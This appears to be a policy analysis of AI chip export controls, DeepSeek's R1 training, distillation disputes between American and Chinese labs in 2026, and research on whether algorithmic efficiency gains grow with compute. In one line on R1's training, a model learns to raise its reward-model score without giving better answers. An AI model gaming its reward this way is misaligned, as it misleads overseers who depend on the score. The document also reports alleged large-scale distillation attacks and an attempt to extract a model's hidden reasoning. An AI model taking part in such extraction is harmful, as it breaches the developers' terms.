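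| Moving staff | Unpublished methods and experience of what fails | The former employer's code, data and chips |
| Reconstruction after a demonstration | Proof that something works, and hints about how | The method itself |
| Distillation | Some of the stronger model's capability | The method that produced it |

Papers spread all the methods in Barnett's catalogue, but closed developers now publish less.

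Staff who change employers can take unpublished methods with them. Epoch AI gives the example of researchers who left OpenAI for Mistral, which has less compute. Others move the opposite way, especially from universities with few chips to companies with many. Epoch AI does not count the moves, but the larger companies pay more and often hire researchers away from competitors. Many of them are also close together in the San Francisco Bay Area, which probably helps know-how pass between them. Chinese developers gain little from staff moves if most Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

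### Reasoning models, from o1 to R1

OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. In *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), it disclosed that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to train the model to work through a problem in a long chain of thought before answering. Its charts showed that accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose steadily with both training compute and the compute used for each answer. The finished o1 solved 74% of that year's problems at the first attempt, compared with 9% for GPT-4o. OpenAI published a few example chains of thought but decided to show users only summaries, partly for "competitive advantage". It did not describe the algorithm, the rewards or the training problems.

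Competitors therefore knew that the approach worked, roughly what it involved, and that more compute would improve the results. Ball (2025), in *What DeepSeek r1 Means—and What It Doesn’t*, thought the breakthrough was relatively simple. A developer rewards a model for correct answers to hard problems and lets it write at length. Epoch AI compares such cases to the four-minute mile, because other laboratories put more effort into a goal once they know someone has reached it.

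DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, 130 days after OpenAI's announcement. It published the weights and a paper describing the training, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The company first trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, from V3's base model without fine-tuning it on worked examples. At each of 10,400 steps, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 problems. Software checked the answers, for example by comparing a mathematical result with the known solution or running a program on test cases. It rewarded correct answers and use of the required format, and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) adjusted the model's parameters based on these rewards. After about 5.3 million answers, accuracy on AIME had risen from 15.6% to 77.9%. The answers had also grown longer, and the model checked its work and tried alternative approaches more often.

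R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English. To produce R1, DeepSeek went back to V3's base model and trained it in four stages:

1. It fine-tuned the base model on several thousand examples of readable reasoning.
2. It applied reinforcement learning as before, with an extra reward for keeping to one language.
3. It fine-tuned the base model again on about 800,000 examples, including reasoning answers that it had generated and filtered.
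4. It ran 1,700 more steps of reinforcement learning. Only the last 400 used reward models trained to predict which answers people prefer, because with longer use the model learned to raise its score without giving better answers.

R1 came close to o1 on reasoning but not on factual recall. DeepSeek compared the two models in the supplement to the peer-reviewed version of its paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. R1 scored 71.5% on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, and the December 2024 version of o1 scored 75.7%. R1 was slightly ahead on the coding test LiveCodeBench, with 65.9% against 63.4%. On SimpleQA, which tests recall of obscure facts, R1 scored 30.1% and o1 scored 47.0%. DeepSeek took o1's results from official reports because o1 was difficult to use from mainland China.

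According to the same supplement, training R1-Zero and R1, including preparing the examples, took 147,000 GPU-hours on H800 chips. That is about 5% of the GPU-hours used for V3, and would cost $294,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. Training the two models took less than 12 days on 512 chips. The GPU-hour total excludes preparatory experiments on a model with 30 billion parameters.

Epoch AI estimates R1's total compute, including pre-training, at about 4e24 FLOP and o1's at 4e25, though it calls the o1 figure speculative. The tenfold ratio is mainly a comparison of the two base models, so it does not show that DeepSeek's way of teaching a model to reason was ten times as efficient. The o1 figure assumes that OpenAI started from GPT-4o and used comparatively little compute for post-training, so it is mostly a guess about GPT-4o's compute. R1's total is mostly V3's pre-training. Even if the chips had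 worked as fast as they did on V3, the 147,000 chip-hours would come to only about 1.8e23 FLOP.

The 130 days are also an imperfect measure of how long the reconstruction took. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, which would make the real lag longer. But DeepSeek had already published GRPO before the announcement, and by December 2024 it had an R1 model good enough to produce training examples for V3. R1 partly continued DeepSeek's own research, and DeepSeek may mainly have learned from OpenAI's announcement that this research was worth scaling up.

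A small team can sometimes reconstruct a closed developer's advance. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the shapes of proteins. A small academic team that knew only the broad outline of its architecture built a similar system, RoseTTAFold, within seven months. According to Epoch AI, RoseTTAFold scored 80.3% on a measure of accuracy, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2, and used roughly half the compute.

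### Who benefited from R1's publication

R1's paper made public a method that closed developers had kept to themselves. It could have helped other closed developers only if they did not already have an equally good one. Epoch AI has heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced reasoning models within about two weeks of o1's announcement. If that is true, Anthropic had a working method more than three months before R1 came out. Ball describes R1 as the first model to match o1 publicly, ahead of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, but the order of public releases is weak evidence of what those companies had in private. Google cites OpenAI, not DeepSeek, for the thinking mode in its Gemma 4 models.

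A company with its own reasoning model could still have found useful details in the paper. DeepSeek explained why it avoided neural reward models for reasoning problems and included a section on failed attempts. Knowing what failed can save a competitor compute even if it has a working method. In response to peer reviewers' comments, the team also clarified what kinds of data it had used, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

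The R1 paper more clearly helped academics and other open developers, who had no access to OpenAI's method. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* reports that researchers working on reasoning found the results inspiring. Several Chinese companies also began releasing open weights after R1, and Epoch AI notes that Baidu cited DeepSeek when it did so. R1's publication therefore probably did more to narrow the lead of companies that already had reasoning models than to improve their models.

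### What distillation transfers

Strictly defined, distillation trains a weaker model on the probabilities that a stronger model assigns to every possible next token, which contain more information than the output token alone. Companies that sell access to closed models generally provide only text, so the current disputes are about training on that text.

A developer that adopts a method can apply it to a larger model and overtake the inventor. Distillation improves a developer's current model, but the developer does not learn from it how to build the next one, so it needs new answers from a stronger model each time the frontier advances.

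DeepSeek tested distillation by using the 800,000 examples it had prepared for R1 to fine-tune smaller models, including four of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. It used no reinforcement learning in this step. Epoch AI collected the scores:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
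| Distilled Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter model kept 95% of R1's score on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, but only about 70% of its scores on AIME and GPQA Diamond, which are harder. The two smallest models started from versions of Qwen specialised in mathematics, so a small general model would probably lose more capability than the table shows.

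The training itself took little compute. The examples contain about 4 billion tokens, and DeepSeek trained on them two or three times. Three passes with the largest Qwen model take about 2.3e21 FLOP, or 1,600 GPU-hours at 4e14 FLOP per second. That is about 1% of the GPU time DeepSeek needed to turn V3 into R1-Zero and R1. This estimate excludes the compute used to pre-train Qwen and to create R1.

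Epoch AI writes that this experiment used the stronger model's probabilities, but DeepSeek describes ordinary fine-tuning on written examples, which anyone with the same text could repeat. A competitor could probably get less from a closed model than DeepSeek did here, though, because DeepSeek had R1's full chains of thought and OpenAI hides those of o1.

Distillation's overall compute savings are much less certain. From the Qwen results, Epoch AI inferred that distillation reduced the pre-training compute needed by several-fold on GPQA Diamond and by multiple orders of magnitude on MATH. Because the two results differed so much, it also looked for evidence from wider sets of tests. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training. OpenAI's "mini" models plausibly have several times fewer parameters than the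 models OpenAI distilled them from, and people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. In April 2026, Epoch AI guessed from this evidence that distillation could save compute several-fold across a broad range of abilities, but probably not tenfold.

That guess combines savings in tokens with savings in parameters, and neither converts directly into savings in compute. Epoch AI also warns that distilled models may do well on particular tests but worse in general, especially when they have to recall facts. A developer that wants a model to reason well in many settings will probably still need to do its own large-scale reinforcement learning, and will need the chips and software to run it.

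### The accusations of 2026

The dispute began with R1, when OpenAI announced that it was reviewing evidence that DeepSeek "may have improperly distilled" its models. Ball thought it very likely that DeepSeek had trained V3 on OpenAI's outputs, because V3 often identified itself as an OpenAI model. DeepSeek states in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* that it pre-trained V3 only on web pages and e-books, but that some of the pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models. V3 could have learned from those answers without DeepSeek intending it, which would also explain the false identifications. But DeepSeek's statement covers V3's pre-training data, not all the examples it used in post-training.

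Liu (2026) reports in *Are China’s ‘AI tigers’ cheating?* that OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China in February 2026 that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride on the capabilities" of American laboratories. DeepSeek had not publicly responded when Liu wrote. The same month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) of extracting capabilities from its Claude models in breach of its terms. Anthropic made larger claims in a report of 10 September, which Exame summarises in *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026).

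| Company accused | Anthropic's claim | Exchanges with Claude | Tokens, if each exchange had 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February 2026 | over 150,000 | 1.5 billion |
| Moonshot | February 2026 | over 3.4 million | 34 billion |
| MiniMax | February 2026 | over 13 million | 130 billion |
| Alibaba | September 2026, for May to July | over 151 million | 1.5 trillion |
| DeepSeek | September 2026, for 14 days in July | over 12 million | 120 billion |

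The last column uses a guess by the researcher Nathan Lambert, which Epoch AI applied to MiniMax. That guess may be far off for the other developers, but it gives a sense of scale. DeepSeek's exchanges in the February claim would amount to less text than DeepSeek used to distil R1 into Qwen, so they cannot explain much of the company's progress unless they were unusually valuable. Alibaba's exchanges would equal about a tenth of V3's pre-training data.

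Not all the counts describe distillation in the usual sense. Anthropic said that DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers for reinforcement learning, and according to Exame, it claimed that Alibaba used Claude for research on reinforcement learning and model architecture. Help with research can improve a developer's methods as well as its current model, but it does not necessarily reveal how Anthropic trained Claude. Anthropic also accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of passing some customers' questions to Claude without telling them. The Insider's *Anthropic обнаружила 5380 фиктивных аккаунтов* reports nearly 300,000 such questions in one case involving Moonshot. Claude's answers went directly to customers, so Anthropic's conclusion that Moonshot also trained on them needs separate evidence.

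On 8 September, US security agencies, including the FBI and the National Security Agency, issued an alert naming six Chinese companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. China's commerce ministry replied that the charges had no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026). On 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026). Lin adds that OpenAI had stopped an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning and linked part of that attempt to people associated with Moonshot.

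The most specific public dispute concerns Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that Moonshot previewed on 16 July 2026. Six days later, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop it. According to Lin, Moonshot told Chinese media that K3's improvements came from changes to its architecture, not from distillation. In Shen (2026), *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, researchers pointed to the lack of evidence for the American claim, and some highlighted K3's technical innovations.

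ASCII.jp's *中国AI「Kimi K3」、Fableを蒸留？* (2026) reported doubts about the timing, because Anthropic had released Fable only on 1 July. Fifteen days could be enough to collect a useful set of answers, if Anthropic is right that DeepSeek managed 12 million exchanges in 14 days, but it is much too short to pre-train a model of K3's size. Given those dates, Fable could have contributed only to the last part of K3's post-training, although Moonshot might have used older Claude models before then.

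Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. This is good evidence that K3's training data included text from Claude. Moonshot may not have collected that text deliberately, since Claude's answers also appear on the web, and the finding does not show how much the text improved the model.

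Comparisons of writing style have the same weakness. Epoch AI mentions an analysis of words that models overuse, which suggested that DeepSeek had switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to Google's. But Epoch AI was unsure what to make of this, partly because it had also heard suggestions that Anthropic's models might have learned from DeepSeek's.

The exchange counts are harder for outsiders to check because they come from Anthropic's own records. Anthropic says it traced the accounts to the companies with high confidence, in some cases with confirmation from industry partners, but its February post doesn't include the data others would need to repeat the analysis. Moonshot's claim about architecture is also hard to verify. Outsiders can inspect the architecture in K3's weights, but they would have to train comparable models with and without the changes to measure how much it contributed.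 Proof of distillation would not show that the architecture was unimportant, because Moonshot could have improved both its architecture and its training data.

Anthropic used its February accusations to defend the chip controls. It argued that the Chinese companies' progress depended in significant part on American models, and that distilling those models at scale required advanced chips. The first claim, if true, would weaken the case that clever methods alone had overcome the controls. The second claim is less convincing because fine-tuning on a few billion tokens takes little compute, though it applies better to reinforcement learning with Claude as the grader, which can take a lot.

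American companies have since made distillation harder. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Tom's Hardware, November 2026) describes stronger defences at Anthropic and cites a report that hidden chains of thought had become a problem for DeepSeek. If Chinese models now improve more slowly, that might show how much they relied on distillation. But the rule on rented chips took effect in the same month, so the two causes will be hard to separate.

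### Copying in both directions

Epoch AI considers three ways in which a developer might compete with one that has ten times as much compute:

1. It can find better methods and improve its data faster than the larger developer.
2. It can reproduce the larger developer's innovations.
3. It can use the larger developer's models, mainly through distillation.

Only better methods and data could put the smaller developer ahead, because reproduction and distillation mainly help it catch up. Each of these three approaches closes the gap only if it helps the smaller developer more than the larger one. Epoch AI doubts that reproduction helps the smaller developer more, because the larger one can copy too. It also cites an economic estimate that when companies working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10%, a firm's own market value rises by 2% to 3%. Market value is a poor measure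 of AI progress, but the estimate gives no reason to expect copying to make up for having a tenth of the compute.

Closed developers may find it easier to copy open developers than the reverse. A closed developer can read an open developer's report on the day it appears and often gets working code too. An open developer has to infer a closed method from a demonstration and test its guesses before training. A company with R1's paper, a base model as good as V3 and 2,000 H800 chips would have needed about three days of computing to repeat the runs that took DeepSeek 147,000 GPU-hours. Preparing the data and software would have taken longer, but the company would have avoided much of the search for a method that worked. Epoch AI adds that even a developer that understood a new closed model on the day of its release might need three months to train its own, while the larger closed developer moved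 further ahead.

Closed developers therefore have the advantage in learning about methods, and they usually have more chips for testing what they read. How large the advantage is depends on how much a demonstration reveals. The idea behind o1 was simple enough for DeepSeek to match within months. A way of preparing data, or an adjustment that keeps a large training run stable, might leave no clear trace in a model's answers and stay private for much longer. The advantage is smaller where open developers keep their data work private.

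Distillation favours the weaker model's developer, because a model improves more when trained on the outputs of a stronger one. It is also the channel most likely to help Chinese developers narrow a gap in capability, if Epoch AI's guess of a several-fold saving is roughly right. But distillation requires access to the stronger model, and a closed developer can keep its most powerful model for itself or for selected customers, though this means giving up sales. The closed developer can still use any method that a Chinese competitor publishes.

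## Whether efficiency gains grow with the amount of compute

A closed developer that copies a Chinese laboratory's method will usually apply it to a larger training run, where the efficiency gain may be larger or smaller. The third premise is that developers with more compute gain at least as much from a method as those with less. Researchers have tested this for only a few methods, mostly in very small models.

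### Gain as a function of compute

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT define compute-equivalent gain as a function, f(C). A model trained with the old method on C FLOP performs as well as one trained with the new method on

C / f(C)

FLOP. Suppose that a small developer can spend 2e24 FLOP on a training run and a large one can spend ten times as much. Both adopt the same new method. The table gives the compute each would have needed to build an equally good model with the old method:

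| Gain from the new method | Small developer | Large developer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 for both (constant f) | 6e24 | 6e25 | 10 |
| 3 for the small, 5 for the large (rising f) | 6e24 | 1e26 | 16.7 |
| 3 for the small, 1 for the large (falling f) | 6e24 | 2e25 | 3.3 |

Scaling laws determine how f behaves. A model's loss measures its error in predicting the next token, and it usually falls with compute according to

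loss − E = A × C^(−α)

Here E is the loss that no model can avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. A is a constant, and α describes how quickly more compute reduces the rest of the loss. Setting the losses of the two methods equal gives

f(C) ∝ C^(1 − α_old / α_new)

If both methods have the same α, f is constant. If the new method has a larger α, f keeps rising for as long as the two scaling laws hold.

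### The transformer and the rule for dividing compute

Anson Ho and others estimated in 2024 that better algorithms had made language model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find out which algorithms were responsible, Gundlach and his colleagues took a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, changed one component at a time, and compared the compute needed to reach a fixed loss. Rotary position embedding cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.44 compared with the original way of encoding position, and SwiGLU cut it by a factor of 1.17 compared with its predecessor. Changes to the schedule for the size of each training step cut it by a factor of less than 1.05.

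The gains did not multiply when combined. The team reversed four changes at once to recreate an early transformer. The separate results implied a loss of efficiency of about 3.5-fold, but the measured loss was only 1.33-fold. Even the whole step to a modern transformer from an LSTM, the kind of network that dominated language modelling before 2017 and reads text one token at a time, gave only 7.9. The team then added estimates from other studies for mixture of experts, better datasets and better ways of splitting text into tokens:

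7.9 × 2 × 3 × 1.6 ≈ 76

That left a factor of about 290 unexplained.

In training runs of both architectures at many sizes, the transformer's efficiency advantage over the LSTM rose from 7.9-fold to 29-fold as the target loss fell. The fitted scaling exponent α was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the efficiency gain f grows as C^0.28, where C is the LSTM's compute, and nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in C. The early transformer's α was 0.089, so the gain from improvements made to the transformer since 2017 rises by only about 10% with each tenfold increase in compute.

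The other scale-dependent change was a new rule for dividing compute between parameters and training tokens. OpenAI's 2020 rule, named after Jared Kaplan, put most additional compute into larger models, while DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla rule put more of it into data. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives formulas for comparing the two. At 1.3e22 FLOP, about the largest budget of 2023 on the trend the study used, Kaplan's rule gives 50 billion parameters and 43 billion tokens, and the Chinchilla rule gives 5.8 billion parameters and 373 billion tokens. The Chinchilla rule needs only about 3.5e21 FLOP to reach the loss that Kaplan's rule reaches with the full budget, a 3.7-fold efficiency gain. The gain is about 1.2-fold at 1e20 FLOP and 18-fold at 1e24, so the largest developers would have lost the most efficiency by following the old rule.

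Extrapolating to 1.3e22 FLOP, the team reconstructed a total gain of 3,360 (the rounded factors below give slightly more). Since the factors multiply, their logarithms add up, which makes it possible to give each one a share:

| Change | Gain | Log of gain (base 10) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352 | 2.55 | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla | 3.7 | 0.57 | 16% |
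| Scale-independent changes | 2.6 | 0.41 | 12% |

The two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total. That total is still 6.5 times smaller than Ho's figure of 22,000, and the team suggests that better data, among other things, might explain the gap.

All of this is extrapolated from tiny models. The transformers in the scaling runs had between 1.6 and 29 million parameters, and the final experiments ran on eight chips for three days. Epoch AI points out that the LSTM runs stayed below 1e17 FLOP, so the result depends on the curves staying straight for another five orders of magnitude. Over that distance, small errors in α have large effects. If the true difference between the two exponents is 25% smaller or larger than measured, the total gain could be from 485 to 35,860, even with the curves fixed to the measured loss at 1e16 FLOP. The paper's abstract gives 6,930 instead of 3,360,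 and earlier figures from the same study, extrapolated to 2025, exceeded 20,000. In every variation the team tried, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain.

Better settings for the LSTM might also reduce the difference, since researchers have spent years working out how to scale transformers but have published little on scaling LSTMs. Earlier studies disagree. Droppo and Elibol (2021) found a larger exponent for transformers in models of sound, while Bansal and colleagues (2022) found little difference in translation between pure transformers and hybrids with LSTMs.

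Cunningham and colleagues nevertheless consider it conclusive that past progress favoured large scales, which is too strong a claim for a result that depends on so long an extrapolation. They illustrate it with an extreme model in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If A doubles from 100 to 200, a developer with T = 1,000 doubles its capability, while one with T = 10 gains nothing. Epoch AI also says that innovations like the transformer give a larger benefit to developers with more compute, but it relies on the MIT study, so this is not independent support.

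Even if the historical result is right, it has little bearing on competition today, because DeepSeek and OpenAI both use transformers and so share the advantage over LSTMs. Gundlach and his colleagues point out that measured efficiency growth also depends on the baseline. A series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts models appears to become 63% more efficient each year when compared with LSTMs, but shows no growth in efficiency when compared with ordinary transformers, over which they assume a constant twofold gain. Premise 3 depends on how f behaves for new methods, measured against the methods that developers already use.

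### A test at two sizes

Sanderson and colleagues at the University of Chicago tried to sort methods into two classes. A compute-independent method gives similar gains at every scale, while a compute-dependent one gives little or no gain in small models and much more in large ones. From published results, they classed the transformer, mixture of experts, sparse attention and multi-query attention as compute-dependent. They classed rotary position embedding, FlashAttention and layer normalisation (the predecessor of RMSNorm) as compute-independent.

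They then trained versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. They measured how many training steps each method needed to match the unmodified model:

| Method | Predicted class | Gain at 50 million | Gain at 110 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
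| Rotary position embedding | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | Independent | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Normalisation, rotary and FlashAttention together | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |

The two supposedly compute-dependent methods did better in the larger model, as predicted, but their gains were still below 1, which means they made training slightly less efficient. The experiment therefore leaves open whether they would improve efficiency in even larger models. The loss figures are also hard to reconcile with these gains. In the larger model, both methods ended with a lower loss than the unmodified version (3.535 and 3.418 against 3.542), which by the team's definition should have given gains of at least 1.

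The methods classed as independent of compute fit their class even less well. Their combined gain fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size, so on these figures they help small developers more. The drop may be due to short training, because each model trained for only 50,000 steps. The full-size model needs about 600,000 to converge, and a larger model is further from converging after the same number of steps. Developers also still use rotary position embedding in models thousands of times larger, and they would have little reason to do so if the benefit disappeared. Two model sizes so close together can't establish the shape of f for any of these methods.

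The classification also combines different kinds of scale. Sanderson and colleagues call multi-query attention compute-dependent mainly because it saves memory when a large model runs. In the original experiments, it cut the time to generate each token 12-fold but barely changed training time. Sparse attention helps with very long texts, whatever the size of the training run. FlashAttention does not change the FLOP count, but it sped up training 1.3-fold for the smaller model and 1.5-fold for the larger.

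### Muon from small models to large ones

Muon is a more useful test because several groups have compared it with AdamW, the usual optimiser, in models with billions of parameters. Early results suggested a constant f. Moonshot found little difference in scaling exponents between the two optimisers. *Muon: Training and Trade-offs with Latent Attention and MoE* reports that Muon's roughly twofold saving in FLOP was consistent across model sizes and even improved slightly.

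Later comparisons found smaller gains. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026), models with 1.2 billion parameters needed only about 10% more training tokens with AdamW than with standard Muon. A modified version called MuonH, which controls the overall size of the tables of parameters, raised that figure to 20% to 30%, and its advantage grew with longer training. MuonH also beat AdamW in a model with 8 billion parameters, though the researchers chose the settings for both runs by hand. The difference between 10% and Moonshot's near-doubling may not come from scale, because a team that tunes AdamW more carefully will find a smaller gain for Muon.

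The answer also depends on whether researchers count training steps or hours. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) compares Muon and AdamW in image generators with 1.3 to 15 billion parameters. Muon had the lower loss after the same number of steps at all four sizes, and its best images scored 12.9% to 19.1% better on a measure of quality. But each Muon step takes longer, and AdamW reached the same intermediate losses sooner at every size. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) found a similar result in small language models. Muon did better in every comparison on equal data, but AdamW did better on training time because the Muon software took up more than half of Muon's training time. These tests used one chip and unoptimised code, so a large company with good engineers could probably run Muon faster.

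Muon's advantage is clearer when a developer spreads a training run over more chips by processing more data in each step. Beyond some point, part of the extra data is wasted. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports that AdamW became unstable and gave diminishing returns as the data per step increased, while Muon remained stable and reached a lower loss. Muon therefore favours developers with many chips, even if the FLOP savings are the same for everyone.

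Other evidence suggests that Muon's advantage could reverse. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (Li, Gai and colleagues, 2026) compares models after fine-tuning, which is closer to how people use them. AdamW produced the better model when there was enough pre-training data, and it overtook Muon at fewer tokens per parameter in larger models. Li and colleagues attribute this to how well a model withstands disruption from fine-tuning. With a lot of pre-training data, AdamW leaves the correct token's score further above the wrong ones, relative to how widely the wrong scores vary. If the pattern holds in frontier models, f would fall below 1 for the developers that use the most data.

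The largest public training runs don't settle whether efficiency gains grow with compute. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens with a version of Muon and saw no sudden jumps in loss. This is good evidence that Muon works at that scale, but it doesn't show how much compute Muon saved, which would require a matching run with AdamW.

### How the recent open methods behave

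The historical result depends on the transformer and the Chinchilla rule, both developed by Google or its subsidiary DeepMind. The evidence on f is limited for the methods that Chinese developers published from 2024 onwards, and it varies by method.

Mixture of experts is the best candidate for an efficiency gain that grows with compute. Gundlach and his colleagues assumed a constant twofold gain and left its scaling to future work. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that this is too low, citing estimates of 7-fold at 1e22 FLOP from one paper and 20-fold at 1e20 FLOP from another. The larger estimate is for the smaller run, so the two don't fit a single rising curve, but both papers found that the gain grew with compute. A developer with more chips can also more easily hold all the inactive experts in memory.

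The value of latent attention and DeepSeek's sparse attention depends mainly on how long the texts are and how many people use the model. A small developer serving long documents could gain more from them than a large one training on short texts. A company with millions of users saves more in total, but its bill was also larger to begin with. DeepSeek's schedules for overlapping communication with computation help most where the links between chips are slow. American developers can buy chips with faster links, so they have less to gain from them.

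Reinforcement learning might work better in larger models, because a model has to solve a problem at least occasionally before it can learn from rewards. Forethought cites several studies in which small models stopped improving much earlier than large ones, but considers the evidence suggestive rather than conclusive. Even if reinforcement learning as a whole does work better in large models, that would not show that group relative policy optimisation's advantage over the alternatives grows with scale.

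Some methods probably have a falling f. Forethought mentions a paper on data filtering that found that discarding poor text helps when compute is scarce, but that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all.

Premise 3 therefore looks reasonable for mixture of experts and plausible for Muon, at least before fine-tuning. It is doubtful for methods that work around slow links or scarce memory. The stronger claim that efficiency gains generally grow with compute is well supported only for changes that every serious developer made years ago.

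### Estimates of the yearly rate of progress

If gains depend on scale, no single number can describe how fast algorithms improve. Researchers have estimated one anyway, usually as the factor by which the training compute needed for a given capability falls each year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the results of many tests on one scale so that they could compare models that had never taken the same test. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett works, published a much higher estimate the same month in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Epoch AI collected these and other estimates and added a guess of its own:

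| Source | Yearly factor | Range | Covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and others, 2024 | 3 | 1.5 to 64 | Pre-training |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 3 | 2 to 40 | Mostly pre-training |
| Ho and colleagues, December 2025 | 6 | 2 to 50 | Mostly pre-training |
| Epoch AI | 10 | 2 to 50 | All training |
| MIRI, December 2025 | 20 | 2 to 200 | All training |

The ranges are not strictly comparable. The first two are 95% confidence intervals, the third covers different families of models, and the last two are subjective 80% intervals.

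Much of the difference arises because MIRI measured catch-up, meaning how quickly later developers reach a capability that someone else has already demonstrated. Imitation and distillation should make catch-up faster than progress at the frontier. MIRI's data also covers 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training, while the 2024 study's data ends in 2023 and covers only pre-training. Reasoning models make the comparison harder because they score higher partly by using more compute for each answer, which these estimates don't count. Later developers may also have tuned their models to the tests.

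The estimates also depend on the statistical method. For each level of capability, MIRI drew a line through the models that had reached it with the least compute up to that point. The median of those lines gives a 16-fold yearly improvement and a weighted average gives 57-fold, which is why MIRI's headline range is 16 to 60. Individual lines, some through only two models, gave anything from 2-fold to 30,000-fold. In the comments below *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic took this spread as a sign that the method was unreliable and suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, were driving the results. Without them, the weighted average fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. The main method of Ho and colleagues gives 6-fold, but a simpler regression on their data gives 20-fold.

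*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of algorithmic progress that fall between about 3-fold and 4-fold a year, one of them Amodei's guess. Although these estimates roughly agree, they may share the same error. Developers with better methods may also tend to train on more or less data than others, and a statistical model can then confuse the effect of the data with that of the methods. In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025), Whitfill made a first guess that this confusion leads to overstating the rate of progress by a factor of nine. That factor applies to the exponent, so a threefold yearly improvement would shrink to about 1.13-fold.

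Other evidence makes such a low figure hard to believe. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b did much better than GPT-3 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with the same training compute, which implies a two- to fivefold gain a year. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, however, DeepSeek-V3's methods would have to be about a million times as efficient as those of GPT-2, released six years earlier. Epoch AI doubts that architecture and training algorithms changed that much, which is partly why it gives so much credit to better data. It adds that models had recently improved without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by algorithms whose gains depend on scale.

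Growth in compute can also look like progress in algorithms. Using the earlier figures from the MIT study, Forethought calculates that efficiency doubled every 7 months (3.3-fold a year) for developers that kept up with the largest training runs, but only every 13 months (1.9-fold a year) for one that stayed at 1e18 FLOP. The estimates in the table can't be used to test this difference. The statistical models mostly assume that gains are the same at every scale, and Epoch AI says the simpler methods have too little good data to detect a difference.

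## What a shared efficiency gain does to a gap in compute

Even if closed developers adopt every published method and gain as much from it as anyone else, the argument still depends on its fourth premise, that the goal of the controls is a relative lead. A gain that everyone shares can leave that lead intact and still let a weaker developer reach a dangerous capability years sooner.

### The access effect and the performance effect

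Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, derived both effects from a simple model:

performance = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the money a developer spends on training compute, f_h is the computation that money buys, and f_a is the performance that computation produces with the algorithms available at the time. Both functions improve over time. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on the ImageNet test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The access effect is that far more people could afford to train that classifier in 2021. The performance effect is that anyone who spent $1,000 in 2021 could train a better one.

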